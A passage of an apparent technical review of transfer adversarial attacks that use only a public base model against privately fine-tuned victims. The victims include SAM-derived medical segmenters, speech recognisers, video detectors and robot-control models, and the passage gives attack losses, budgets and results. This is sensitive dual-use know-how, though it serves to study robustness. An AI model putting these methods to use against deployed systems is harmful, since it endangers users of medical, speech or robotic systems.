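where *J_B*(*x*), the Jacobian, records how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. If the owner trains only the last layer, the attacker can compute *J_B*(*x*) exactly and lacks only the second factor. If the owner tunes all the weights, the Jacobian changes too, and the attacker has only an approximation of it. The argument from private data should therefore be stronger for owners who tune the whole model.

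The attacker still has to know or guess which base model the owner used. Owners do not have to disclose this, but many private models are probably built on a few popular base models.

### Early evidence from digit classifiers

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared victims fine-tuned from the surrogate with victims trained from scratch. In one test, the surrogate was trained on 60,000 MNIST digits and the victim on 74 images from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. In a third arrangement, both models started from a network trained on house numbers. The attack was the one-step gradient sign method, with a perturbation budget equivalent to about 16/255.

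| How the victim started | Accuracy under the transfer attack |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Over 80% |
| The same house-number model as the surrogate | 70.59% |
| The surrogate's own weights | 17.53% |

To compare transfer with a white-box attack, Zhang and colleagues use the measure

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w}$$

where *a_b* is the victim's accuracy under the transfer attack and *a_w* its accuracy under a white-box attack. If the white-box attack leaves 20% accuracy and the transfer attack leaves 15%, γ is −0.25. A negative value means that the transfer attack does more damage, and this happened with the USPS victim fine-tuned from the MNIST surrogate. The likely reason is that a single gradient step is a weak white-box attack on a fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to make input gradients smaller, and an iterative attack would probably have done better.

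Fine-tuning also made the victim models look more robust in white-box tests. Starting from a model trained on house numbers raised an MNIST classifier's accuracy under the white-box attack from 50.86% to 84.96%. An owner who ran only white-box tests would conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer and would miss the danger of transfer attacks from the base model.

These were small five-layer networks, and the surrogate had the same ten classes as the victim. Neither condition is typical when a company adapts a large public model to its own task.

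### A test of 352 fine-tuned models

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, ran a much larger test with 21 public backbones. The backbones had five architectures, from the old convolutional network AlexNet to small transformers, and had all learned without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by adding colour to grey ones. The researchers adapted each backbone in every combination of three choices:

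- The dataset was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets or Oxford Flowers.
- The tuning mode was either full tuning, which changes all the weights, or training of only the new classification layers.
- The depth was one or three new layers.

This makes 16 models for each backbone. The full set of 352 models also appears to include a second batch of 16 from one backbone. Each model served as the victim, with the 15 other models from its backbone as surrogates. Without the second batch, this gives 5,040 pairs, so the reported total of about 20,000 comparisons presumably includes several attacks on each pair.

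Arakelyan and colleagues simulated an attacker who does not know some detail of the victim by using a surrogate that differs from the victim in that detail. They then measured how far the transfer attack fell short of a white-box attack on the same victim. The gap was largest when the attacker did not know the tuning mode, followed by the dataset and then the depth. Transfer attacks were nearly as strong as white-box attacks when the victim's owner had trained only the new layers. They were much weaker against fully tuned victims, where the attacker's knowledge made almost no difference.

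This suggests that full tuning itself provides the protection, not secrecy about the tuning mode. Arakelyan and colleagues found further support in a separate analysis of the entropy of each victim's output, which is high when the model spreads its confidence over many classes. To see which choices affected entropy under attack, they used the *F*-statistic, which compares the variation between groups of models with the variation within them. The *F*-statistic was 1,238.7 for the victim's tuning mode and 0.5 for the surrogate's. Entropy is only an indirect sign of success, since an attack can make a model confidently wrong.

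### The backbone attack

The same researchers also tried an attack that uses the public backbone alone, with no fine-tuned surrogate. It is PGD with a different loss. Instead of raising a classification error, each step increases the cosine distance between the backbone's features for the altered image and its features for the original. In symbols, the attack solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\; 1-\cos\bigl(B(x'),\,B(x)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every input value } i$$

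PGD's random starting point is essential here because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the original image, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to follow. The attack needs no labels, no queries and none of the owner's data. Its loss is much like that of Beyond ImageNet Attack, but here the victim was fine-tuned from the same public model that the attack is computed on.

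The attacker often does not need to know the private last layer. Suppose the backbone gives an image the features (3, 4) and the attack changes them to (4, −3), at right angles to the original. The clinic's last layer multiplies each feature by a private weight, adds the results, and reports melanoma if the sum is above 2.

| Private weights | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
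| (1, 1) | 7 | 1 | Melanoma missed |
| (0, 1) | 4 | −3 | Melanoma missed |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | Melanoma still reported |

The attacker does not know which weights the clinic has, but the attack defeats two of these three possibilities.

For some base models, the features of all images lie in roughly the same direction, so the cosine between any two images is high and is a poor measure of their similarity. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the average features of a set of images before computing the cosine. In their example, one altered picture fooled both a classifier and a segmentation model built on the same base model, while attacks designed for one task transferred less well to the other.

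In the tests by Arakelyan and colleagues, the backbone attack beat almost all the surrogates tuned with partial knowledge. It worked with every tuning mode, dataset and depth, and came close to white-box strength. It is surprising that a plain backbone should be a better surrogate than one fine-tuned to imitate the victim. Geometry offers a possible explanation for fully tuned models. Suppose that tuning moves the weights of both surrogate and victim a distance *d* away from the backbone, and that the cosine of the angle between the two directions is ρ. Then

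$$\lVert \theta_s-\theta_v\rVert^2 = 2d^2(1-\rho)$$

while the squared distance from the backbone to the victim is only *d*². The surrogate is closer to the victim than the backbone is only if ρ is above one half. An attacker who tunes on the wrong dataset may therefore end up further from the victim than at the start. The experiments do not test this explanation, and the distance between two sets of weights is only a rough guide to gradient alignment.

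The most direct test of the argument from private data used a single backbone, a ResNet-50. Arakelyan and colleagues trained two sets of models from it, one as victims and the other as surrogates, with the same datasets and settings except for the batch size, the number of images processed at once. The attacker therefore had the victims' training data and everything else except their final weights. On average, attacks from these surrogates did no better than the backbone attack, so an attacker who already had the backbone gained nothing from also having the private data.

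### Weak points in the backbone study

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack was much stronger than a query-based attack, but the query-based attack was a random search limited to 10 queries per image. They write in their literature review that such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. Beating this one therefore shows little, and the comparison with white-box attacks is more informative.

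The success rate is a second problem, because it includes the victim's errors on unaltered images. For the five backbones that had learned to add colour, average transfer rates were 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100, close to the 90% and 99% error rates of random guessing. Either the attack reduced these models to guessing or they were already guessing, and the success rate doesn't show which. This matters less when comparing with the white-box result on the same victim, since both figures include the same initial errors.

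### Speech recognition in five languages

Nafez and colleagues studied large speech models of the kind that companies adapt. They mainly wanted to develop a defence, but first measured how well attacks transfer to ordinary fine-tuned models. They used four public models: two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, Meta's MMS, and a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. They fine-tuned each one on about 30 hours of speech in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, recorded by volunteers.

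The attack applies 50 rounds of PGD with momentum to the sound wave, using only the base model. A fixed limit on each value would be audible in a quiet recording and negligible in a loud one, so the limit depends on the average power *P*(*x*) of the recording:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P(x)}{10^{2.7}}} \approx 0.045\sqrt{P(x)}$$

The noise then has at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy. It can sound like a faint hiss in the pauses, but the words stay easy to understand.

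The table gives word error rates in per cent. The Polish, Portuguese and Arabic figures are averages over the four models. For Finnish and Vietnamese, Nafez and colleagues tested only Whisper Medium, with about two and a half hours of training speech.

| Language | Base model, clean | Base model, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 15.1 | 113.2 | 10.1 | 81.3 |
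| Portuguese | 22.2 | 148.7 | 14.8 | 91.8 |
| Arabic | 36.2 | 146.0 | 24.3 | 104.6 |
| Finnish | 19.8 | 132.9 | 15.8 | 96.3 |
| Vietnamese | 27.4 | 157.7 | 20.7 | 94.3 |

In every language, fine-tuning made the model more accurate on clean speech and somewhat less vulnerable to the attack. Across the first three languages, the attack raised the word error rate by about 111 points for the base models and 76 points for the fine-tuned ones, so it kept roughly two thirds of its effect. The character error rate under attack was 75.2% for the base models and 48.3% for the fine-tuned ones. Some of the fine-tuned models' output still resembled what the speaker had said, but a transcript with that many errors is useless for most purposes.

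The models failed in different ways. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece on its earlier output, so one mistake can lead to more. It got stuck repeating itself or produced fluent text unrelated to the recording. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. A reader could not tell from such a transcript that something had gone wrong. The other two kinds of model mostly broke words into meaningless fragments.

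Nafez and colleagues describe the transfer attack as nearly as strong as a white-box attack, but they ran white-box attacks only on models trained with a defence. The gap between the two attacks on ordinary fine-tuned models is therefore unknown. They ran each experiment once and give no error bars, although chance is very unlikely to explain a rise of 76 points. All the attacks were untargeted, so the results do not show whether an attacker could make a fine-tuned model write a chosen sentence.

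### From 30 to 1,000 hours of private data

Thirty hours is little data for a large speech model, so Nafez and colleagues tested whether more fine-tuning would protect a model from transfer attacks. They fine-tuned Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. They saved a copy of each model after 30 hours and then every 100 hours, and attacked every copy with adversarial examples built on the base model.

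The error rate on clean speech fell steadily as the models trained on more private data. Under attack, it fell by only 4 to 5 points between 30 and 1,000 hours of data, and remained at about 82%.

Nafez and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and does not come from a shortage of training data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one language and two models. The models went through the data only once, and the main experiments used a small learning rate, so the weights may have stayed close to those of the base model. The base models could also already transcribe Polish, so fine-tuning did not change the task. A thousand hours of unfamiliar data might have changed the models more.

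### Text classifiers and language models

Attacks on text models swap words for synonyms or alter a few letters instead of adding noise. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, applied six such attacks to models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They selected ten pairs in which one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. On average, 78.57% of the inputs that fooled the original model also fooled the fine-tuned one, although the paper's introduction gives 71.3%. For ordinary test inputs, the success rate was 58.24%.

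The paper's description leaves it unclear whether the fine-tuned models received the same altered sentences or whether the researchers reran the attack from the same starting sentences. If they reran it, the figure would show that some sentences are easy to attack on both models, which is a weaker finding than transfer.

Fine-tuning also changed the success rate of direct attacks, which rose by an average of 16.84 points in the eight pairs based on BERT, a widely used language model, and fell in the two pairs based on Electra, a related design. Electra is pretrained to spot replaced words, which Qin and colleagues suggest may help it resist attacks that replace words.

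*One Leak Away* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuned versions of larger language models inherit weaknesses in their safeguards from the base model.

### When private tuning protects

Private fine-tuning seems to protect a model most when the owner changes all the weights and the new data differ greatly from the base model's training data. It protects least when the owner trains only the last layers, because the earlier layers still compute the same features as the public model, which the attacker can inspect.

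Many owners choose something in between and train a small number of extra weights while the original ones stay fixed. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to existing layers, while adapter methods insert small new modules between them. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) tests how well attacks transfer between models tuned in these ways. Attacks built on a model with one kind of adapter left a victim with another kind at 40.71% accuracy and a LoRA victim at 49.14%. Using a different method from the attacker's raised the victim's accuracy by only about 8 points.

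Full fine-tuning protects the target more, but is not enough by itself. In Arakelyan and colleagues' study, it greatly weakened attacks from other fine-tuned models but did not stop the backbone attack. Cong and colleagues' EEG attacks transferred to fully tuned victims as well as to those with only a new last layer. In the speech models, most of the attack's effect survived even though tuning changed the encoder, which computes the features.

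Some attacks transfer less reliably than the backbone attack. Images that Schaeffer and colleagues tuned to one model's text output failed even on some near-copies of that model. These images depended on the model's exact response, while the backbone attack only has to disturb features that the owner has reason to keep.

Transfer was intermediate in *TRAP*, a 2026 study of robot-control models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. An attack on a fine-tuned version of one such model, MolmoAct, succeeded 48.05% of the time on that version and 18.39% of the time on the pretrained model it came from. *TRAP* presents this as a warning to owners who privately fine-tune public models, but the attack went in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model to the public one. The result shows that fine-tuning separated the two models considerably, but it doesn't show how well an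 attack developed on the public model would work on a fine-tuned one.

Some evidence suggests that transfer attacks are less successful when the fine-tuning data is further from the original domain, but the results are inconsistent. Excluding the five colour-based backbones, the average transfer rates in the backbone study were 74% on CIFAR-100, 54% on CIFAR-10, 47% on pets and 30% on flowers. The low rate on flowers fits this pattern, since they are a specialised subject that ImageNet hardly covers. But most of these backbones were trained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, so the pet pictures should have been among the easiest targets. Differences in the victim models' accuracy before the attack may explain some of this.

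Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how the distance between the base model's training data and the new task affects transfer. They fine-tuned MNIST classifiers from two base models, one trained on 5,000 handwritten digits from USPS and the other on 5,000 photographs of house numbers. The classifier that started from handwritten digits was more accurate and more robust to white-box attacks, but it was also more vulnerable to attacks built on its base model. In a test with coloured digits, attacks transferred less well from surrogate to victim when both models started from a network trained on handwritten digits than when they were trained independently.

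In the medical experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, shared pretraining helped the attacker most where it also improved the target model's accuracy most. An owner who gains a lot from a public base model should therefore expect an attacker to gain from it too, even if the fine-tuning data are private.

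## Attack methods that need only the public model

The backbone attack disturbs the features that a public model computes and requires no knowledge of the victim's task. Several newer methods build on this by trying to make the disturbance survive fine-tuning. The most detailed study concerns the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model from Meta that outlines objects in images. On a medical model derived from SAM, a standard attack cut the Dice score from 81.88 to 40.83, and the study's new method cut it to 5.22. One part of the new method accounts for most of the improvement, though probably for a different reason than its designers give.

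### SAM's encoder as the target

SAM has three parts. A large image encoder turns the picture into features. A small prompt encoder does the same for the user's prompt, such as a click on an object or a box around it. A small mask decoder combines the two and outputs the mask.

People who adapt SAM to a new task usually fine-tune its image encoder and train the prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. An attacker can therefore learn little about the victim's decoder from the public one, but the two image encoders remain related. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore targets the image encoder. The attacker has the public SAM and the image to alter, but cannot query the victim's model or access its training data or task. As in the backbone attack, the attacker moves the image's features as far as possible from the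 original's, so that a decoder relying on them will probably fail.

### How fine-tuning bends the attack's direction

The weakness of this plan is that the attacker follows the public encoder's gradient, while the victim's encoder has a different one. Xia and colleagues describe the difference with the chain rule. Treat the encoder as *m* layers in sequence, and let *J_i* be the matrix that records how fast the output of layer *i* changes with its input. Fine-tuning adds an unknown matrix *H_i* to each *J_i*. With ∇*L* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the final features, the white-box direction *g_v* and the attacker's direction *g_s* are

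$$g_v = \nabla L\,(J_m+H_m)\cdots(J_1+H_1), \qquad g_s = \nabla L\,J_m\cdots J_1$$

The deviation is *g_v* − *g_s*. For two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$g_v - g_s = \nabla L\,\bigl(H_2J_1 + J_2H_1 + H_2H_1\bigr)$$

With 12 layers, there are 4,095 such terms, and each contains at least one unknown matrix. The attacker can't compute any of them.

The formula shows that there is a deviation unless the terms cancel, but not how large it can be. Suppose each fine-tuned layer turns the gradient by an extra 5 degrees. If all the turns go the same way, 12 layers turn it by 60 degrees and the cosine between the two directions falls to 0.5. By the first-order account, about half of the attack's effect then remains. After 18 layers, the angle is 90 degrees and no effect remains. If the turns alternate between left and right, they cancel and the attack keeps its full effect. The formula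 allows all three outcomes, so only an experiment can show how much fine-tuning weakens an attack.

It also leaves out the effect of the different inputs to each *J_i*. Both products use the victim's internal features, but the attacker has only the public model's features, so each *J_i* also differs somewhat between the two models.

### A starting perturbation learned in advance

Xia and colleagues propose two remedies. The first starts each attack from a perturbation that already disturbs the encoder on most images. They reason that a weakness common to many images probably belongs to the encoder itself and may survive fine-tuning. This is a hypothesis, since a perturbation can work on every image and still depend on the encoder's exact weights.

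The attacker learns the starting perturbation δ once, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 images from SAM's own training set. It has two goals:

- Added to an ordinary image without further changes, δ should move the features past a set threshold.
- After five more sign-gradient steps on a particular image, it should move them as far as possible.

To combine the goals, the attacker uses Reptile, a method of meta-learning, which means learning a starting point from which later learning is fast. In each update, the attacker starts from the current δ and improves it separately for each goal, which gives two new perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. Then δ moves towards their average:

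$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\cdot\frac{(\delta_1-\delta)+(\delta_2-\delta)}{2}$$

The step size η was 1, so δ moved all the way to the average of the results for the two goals. For example, if δ changes a pixel by 2/255, and the updates for the two goals move this change to 6/255 and 4/255, the new change is 5/255.

When the attacker has an image to alter, an extra step first adjusts δ to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs. This is meant to help with unfamiliar images such as CT scans. The main attack then runs for ten rounds.

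*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) also uses Reptile to learn a starting perturbation, but for targeted attacks. These attacks need a new perturbation for each target, and a good starting point reduces the work of finding it.

### The gradient robust loss

The other remedy changes the loss. The attacker does not know the matrices *H_i*, so Xia and colleagues replace each with random noise multiplied by the layer's own gradient. An attack that works despite this noise should also work despite the real change. After some simplification, the attack maximises

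$$\Bigl\lVert\, \Delta y^m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\nu_i\cdot\Delta y^i \,\Bigr\rVert$$

where Δ*y^i* is the difference between the altered and original images' features at layer *i*, and ν_i is random noise. An ordinary feature-level attack on the last layer would maximise only the size of Δ*y^m*. The new loss adds random multiples of the differences at all the earlier layers.

The loss simplifies the noisy product of gradients more loosely than it appears to. In the product, noise at one layer passes through the gradients of every later layer. The loss leaves out these factors and adds the noisy difference from each layer directly to the final one.

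The method is fast once the starting perturbation exists. Producing an altered image took 0.36 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.32 seconds for the standard momentum attack and about 4 seconds for the slowest method in the comparison.

### Results on scans, shadows and camouflage

The attacks targeted three models that other researchers had derived from SAM. One outlines organs in CT scans, one finds shadows, and one finds camouflaged objects. Every attack ran for ten rounds with a budget of 10/255. The table shows the Dice score for organs, on a scale of 0 to 100, and an error rate for shadows, where a higher number means a stronger attack. For camouflaged objects, it shows a similarity score from 0 to 1 between the predicted and true masks on the largest of three datasets.

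| Attack | Organs (Dice) | Shadows (error) | Camouflage (similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Momentum | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| Momentum with random resizing | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.435 |
| Intermediate-layer attack (ILPD) | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 |
| Shuffled and rotated image blocks (BSR) | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 |
| Xia and colleagues' attack | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

The new attack did much better than the older ones on CT scans and shadow masks, which are far from what SAM learned. Camouflaged objects appear in natural photographs like those in SAM's training set, and all the attacks did similar damage on them. ILPD was slightly stronger than the new attack on one of the other two camouflage datasets and about even with it on the remaining one.

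Xia and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the features inside the public and fine-tuned encoders. The momentum attack moved them much further in the public SAM than in the medical and shadow models, but almost as far in the camouflage model. Their own attack moved features only slightly less in each of the three fine-tuned models than in the public one. This supports the idea that the older attack overfits to the public encoder, and that overfitting weakens the attack more when the target's encoder differs more from the public one.

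An ablation, which tests each remedy separately, shows which one is responsible.

| Momentum attack with | Organs (Dice) | Shadows (error) | Camouflage (similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| Starting perturbation only | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| Robust loss only | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| Both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

On CT scans, the robust loss alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. The starting perturbation helps a little in every case and contributes most of the small gain on camouflaged objects, where the encoders are already close. On shadows, using both gives a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

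These differences are too large to be due to chance. When Xia and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds on a subset of the images, the medical Dice score was 2.0 (standard deviation 0.3) under their attack and 31.4 (standard deviation 1.1) under the momentum attack. Adding their attack to an older one generally strengthens the older one, but the combination can be weaker than their attack alone. Adding it to PGN, an older method, raised the shadow error from 5.16 to 33.98, but adding it to random resizing raised the error only from 4.39 to 5.48, less than half of what their attack achieves alone.

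These results are limited evidence about models whose owners tune all the weights, because all three victims keep the encoder's original weights. The medical model uses LoRA, and the other two use adapters. The experiment therefore tests a fairly mild form of fine-tuning, even though the tasks and images differ greatly.

### A region of attacks instead of a single one

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to an encoder with all its weights fine-tuned. The method looks for a region of successful perturbations rather than a single one, on the theory that a region is more likely to overlap with the target model's weaknesses. It has no term that imitates fine-tuning.

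The region is a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points. A simplex with three corners is a triangle. Each corner is an altered version of the same image, and the attacker adjusts the corners to maximise

$$\text{average feature distance over the simplex} \;+\; \lambda\,\log(\text{volume})$$

The first part keeps the whole region harmful, and the second makes it large. The attacker then draws random weights and submits the weighted average of the corners. If three corners change a pixel by 10, 4 and −2 (out of 255), weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 change it by 5.8. The average can't exceed the largest change among the corners, so it stays within the budget.

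The method also replaces the resource-intensive starting perturbation, using only 40 images from SAM's training set. The first corner is an altered image whose features are far from the original's but close to the average features of those 40 images. Qin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 12.7% over earlier methods across five datasets.

### Video models

The later paper *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks video models, starting from almost the same deviation formula but without using noise. It distinguishes two kinds of victim model. If the owner fine-tunes the encoder, every layer contributes an unknown term, as in SAM. If the owner freezes the encoder and trains only a new output network, or head, the head's gradient is the only unknown.

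Their main addition is a contrastive loss that compares the frames of a video with one another. Let *z_i* be the features of frame *i* before the attack and *z_i*′ its features afterwards. The attack maximises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar frames. The loss is high when the original frame resembles the altered versions of other frames more than its own altered version. To the encoder, each moment then looks as if it belonged somewhere else in the video. The full attack averages this with a mirrored version that starts from the altered frame. It also adds the plain feature distance and a term that makes neighbouring frames less alike.

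The main test is temporal action detection, finding when each action in a long video starts and ends. All the attacks used the public encoder VideoMAE with a budget of 8/255. The table gives mean average precision on one video collection, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Victim | Encoder | No attack | Momentum | Best earlier attack | New attack, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
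| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.40 | 6.73 | 3.55 | 0.12 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17 | 19.18 | 14.17 | 3.05 |

Under the older attacks, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the frozen one, as the formula suggests, but the two detectors also differ in other ways. Fine-tuning gave AdaTAD little protection against the new attack, mostly because of the attack's contrastive loss. Adding this loss to the momentum attack lowered AdaTAD's score from 19.18 to 4.84, while adding only the term for neighbouring frames lowered it to 17.91.

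The gains were less consistent on video question-answering models, which used frozen encoders. On VideoLLaVA, the new attack changed 42.1% of correct answers to wrong ones, averaged over 20 tasks, compared with 29.5% for the best older attack. On LLaVA-NeXT, the corresponding rates were 52.8% and 51.5%. Most of the attack's effect on LLaVA-NeXT therefore comes from access to the victim's encoder, and the new losses add very little.

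### Patches against robot-control models

Robot-control models take a camera image and an instruction, and output movements. An attacker usually can't alter every pixel in the camera image, but might be able to place a printed patch in view. The patch can have any colours, so the attack is limited by the patch's size rather than by how much each pixel can change.

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested square patches covering about 5% of the picture. The same patch has to work on many pictures. Their attack has two goals, both defined on the encoders' features. The first is a contrastive loss like the one for video, but it compares regions of a single picture instead of frames. The second changes how closely the picture's features match the instruction's.

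In this work's best-known result, the patches made the robot model OpenVLA fail at every task, but the attacker had that model's fine-tuned encoder. An appendix reports results for an attacker who has only the base model. The table gives the average failure rate over four groups of simulated tasks, such as moving objects to set places.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Patch made on the base model | Patch made on the victim's encoder |
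|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

Any patch can confuse a robot or hide something it needs to see, so random patches are the right baseline. Measured against that baseline, patches made on the base model had about half the white-box effect on OpenVLA, a third on OpenVLA-OFT and a sixth on π0. Xu and colleagues suggest that the second camera used by OpenVLA-OFT and π0 gives them extra information, and that π0 may be more robust because it saw images from both cameras from the start of training. Fine-tuning protected these models considerably more than it protected the SAM and video models, at least against this attack.

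A stronger patch attack from the same year suggests that the method is partly responsible. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built patches on the public OpenVLA model and tested them on versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Task success fell from 98.25% to 40.25% on a version trained on all four groups of tasks, and from 97% to 61.5% on versions trained on one group each. When the surrogate was a public version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on one of the four groups, success fell further, to 5.75% and 43.5% respectively. A public model closer to the target can therefore be a much more useful surrogate than the original base model.

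Unlike the deviation formula, their theory gives a guaranteed minimum effect. It assumes that a matrix *A* converts the surrogate's features into the victim's, apart from a residual that the patch changes by at most *r*. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by a distance *d*, it moves the victim's by at least

$$\sigma_{\min}(A)\,d - r$$

where σ_min(*A*) is the smallest factor by which *A* can stretch or shrink a vector. With *d* = 10 and *r* = 1, a factor of 0.3 guarantees a shift of at least 2. A factor of 0.05 gives −0.5, which guarantees nothing. Lu and colleagues found that a linear conversion explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features. The remaining third could make *r* large, so the formula explains how a patch can transfer but does not prove that these patches must.

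### Choosing the victim's answer

All of these attacks are untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted attack that doesn't require knowing the victim's classes. The attacker picks a target picture, called a threat image, and alters other images so that the public encoder gives them all the same features as the threat image. If the match is close and the victim uses the same encoder, its private head receives nearly the same input for an altered image as for the threat image and should give both the same answer.

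The attack uses a generator *G* trained on the attacker's own images. With *B* for the public encoder and *t* for the target picture, *G* minimises

$$2\,\lVert B(x+G(x)) - B(t)\rVert_2 + \lVert G(x)\rVert_2$$

The first part matches the features, and the second keeps the perturbation small. A separate clipping step enforces the perturbation budget, but the paper doesn't give the size of that budget.

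Lei and colleagues tested ten public encoders that were trained on CIFAR-10 and not updated for the new task. Average attack success ranged from 60.8% to 100%, depending on which images the attacker had and which the victim classified. The lowest single result was 21.2%, for an attacker with CIFAR-10 images and a victim that classified pictures of animals.

Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned six of the encoders together with new heads on STL-10. The average success rate was at least 99% on five of the resulting models and 84.3% on the sixth. They explain that the encoders were already well trained, so fine-tuning hardly changed them. The test was also easy because STL-10 and CIFAR-10 both contain everyday photographs and share nine of their ten classes. The test does not show that an attacker could choose the answer of a medical model derived from a general one.

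The best loss depends on the attacker's goal. The contrastive loss is useful for untargeted attacks on video, but here it succeeded only about as often as random guessing. It pushes different images apart, while this attack has to move them all to the same point. Using one perturbation for all images also did poorly, with average success between 9% and 76%, depending on the victim's dataset. The generator, which makes a different perturbation for each image, succeeded almost every time in the same tests.

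### Comparing the methods

| Attack | Goal in the public encoder's features | What else the attacker has | Fine-tuned victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Move away from the original at several layers, with noise | 20,000 ordinary images | Organ segmentation | Dice falls from 81.9 to 5.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, video | Make each frame resemble other frames | Nothing | Action detection | Precision falls from 53.2 to 3.1 |
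| Xu and colleagues | Change image regions and their match with the instruction | Camera pictures and instructions | OpenVLA | Failure rises from 25.3% to 75.1% |
| Lu and colleagues, robots | Move away from the original and draw attention to the patch | Camera pictures and instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, all tasks | Success falls from 98.3% to 40.3% |
| Lei and colleagues | Match a chosen picture | A collection of images and the target picture | Classifiers of everyday photographs | Chosen answer in 84% to 100% of cases |

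The results cannot be used to rank the methods, because the victims, measures and perturbation limits all differ. The table shows that the attacker needs little beyond the public model, but every test assumes that the attacker knows which public model the owner started from.

An attack can be much weaker if the attacker chooses the wrong version of the public model. SAM comes in three sizes, and Xia and colleagues attacked each with images built on the others. A momentum attack built on the smallest version reduced that version's average precision to 1.2, but reduced the largest version's only to 24.2.

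Comparisons with older methods also need caution, because a new method can look much better or worse depending on which older attacks it is compared with. Wang and colleagues found in their benchmark that several newer gradient-based attacks did no better than an older one, which they took as a sign of unfair comparisons in the field. An older attack's strength can also depend heavily on the setting. The block-shuffling attack was the strongest older method on CT scans, but in the video test it lowered AdaTAD's score only from 53.17 to 52.50.

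### Whether the noise imitates fine-tuning

The robust loss made the largest difference in the SAM study, and Xia and colleagues attribute its success to noise that stands in for the unknown effect of fine-tuning. The loss may instead regularise the attack by stopping the perturbation from relying on features specific to the public encoder. It might then help against any related model, whether or not the difference comes from fine-tuning.

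Two results seem to support the first explanation. The loss helped most on CT scans, where the victim's task differs greatly from SAM's, and hardly at all on camouflaged objects. It also made white-box perturbations computed on the public SAM more similar to those computed on the medical model. But regularisation would also produce both results. Overfitting to the public encoder does little harm when the victim's encoder is almost the same, and an attack that avoids relying on features specific to either model will produce similar perturbations on both.

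The random noise also poorly imitates how LoRA changed these victims, because the noise has no preferred direction, while LoRA's correction is structured and comes from the new data.

A small example suggests that the loss may instead reward the attack for changing earlier layers, which tend to hold the simpler features that many models share. Suppose the attack changes two features in the last layer by 4 and 1, and the corresponding features in an earlier layer by 0 and 6. The absolute changes in the last layer total 5. If the noise multiplies the earlier changes by 0.5 before they are added to the last layer's, the combined changes are 4 and 4, which total 8. If it multiplies them by −0.5, the combined changes are 4 and −2, for an absolute total of 6. The average of the two totals is 7. If the earlier layer's second change doubles to 12, that average rises to 10, even though the noise still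 averages zero.

The test on SAM's three sizes also points towards regularisation. None of the three is a fine-tuned version of another, yet with the smallest as the surrogate, the full method lowered the largest model's average precision to 8.4, compared with 24.2 for the momentum attack. The method also helped when the largest was the surrogate, but did slightly worse than the momentum attack when the middle one was. These tests used both remedies together, so the starting perturbation may have contributed to the gains.

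Other attacks did well against fine-tuned victims without any such noise. The video attack used the contrastive loss to deal with the same deviation. The stronger robot attack does include a step that imitates a different model. Before each update of the patch, it makes small changes to the picture that weaken the patch's effect, as if the surrogate had been adversarially trained. Leaving this step out raised the victim's task success only from 61.5% to 62.25%, a negligible difference with 100 attempts per group of tasks. Without the loss on the encoder's features, task success rose to 85.75%.

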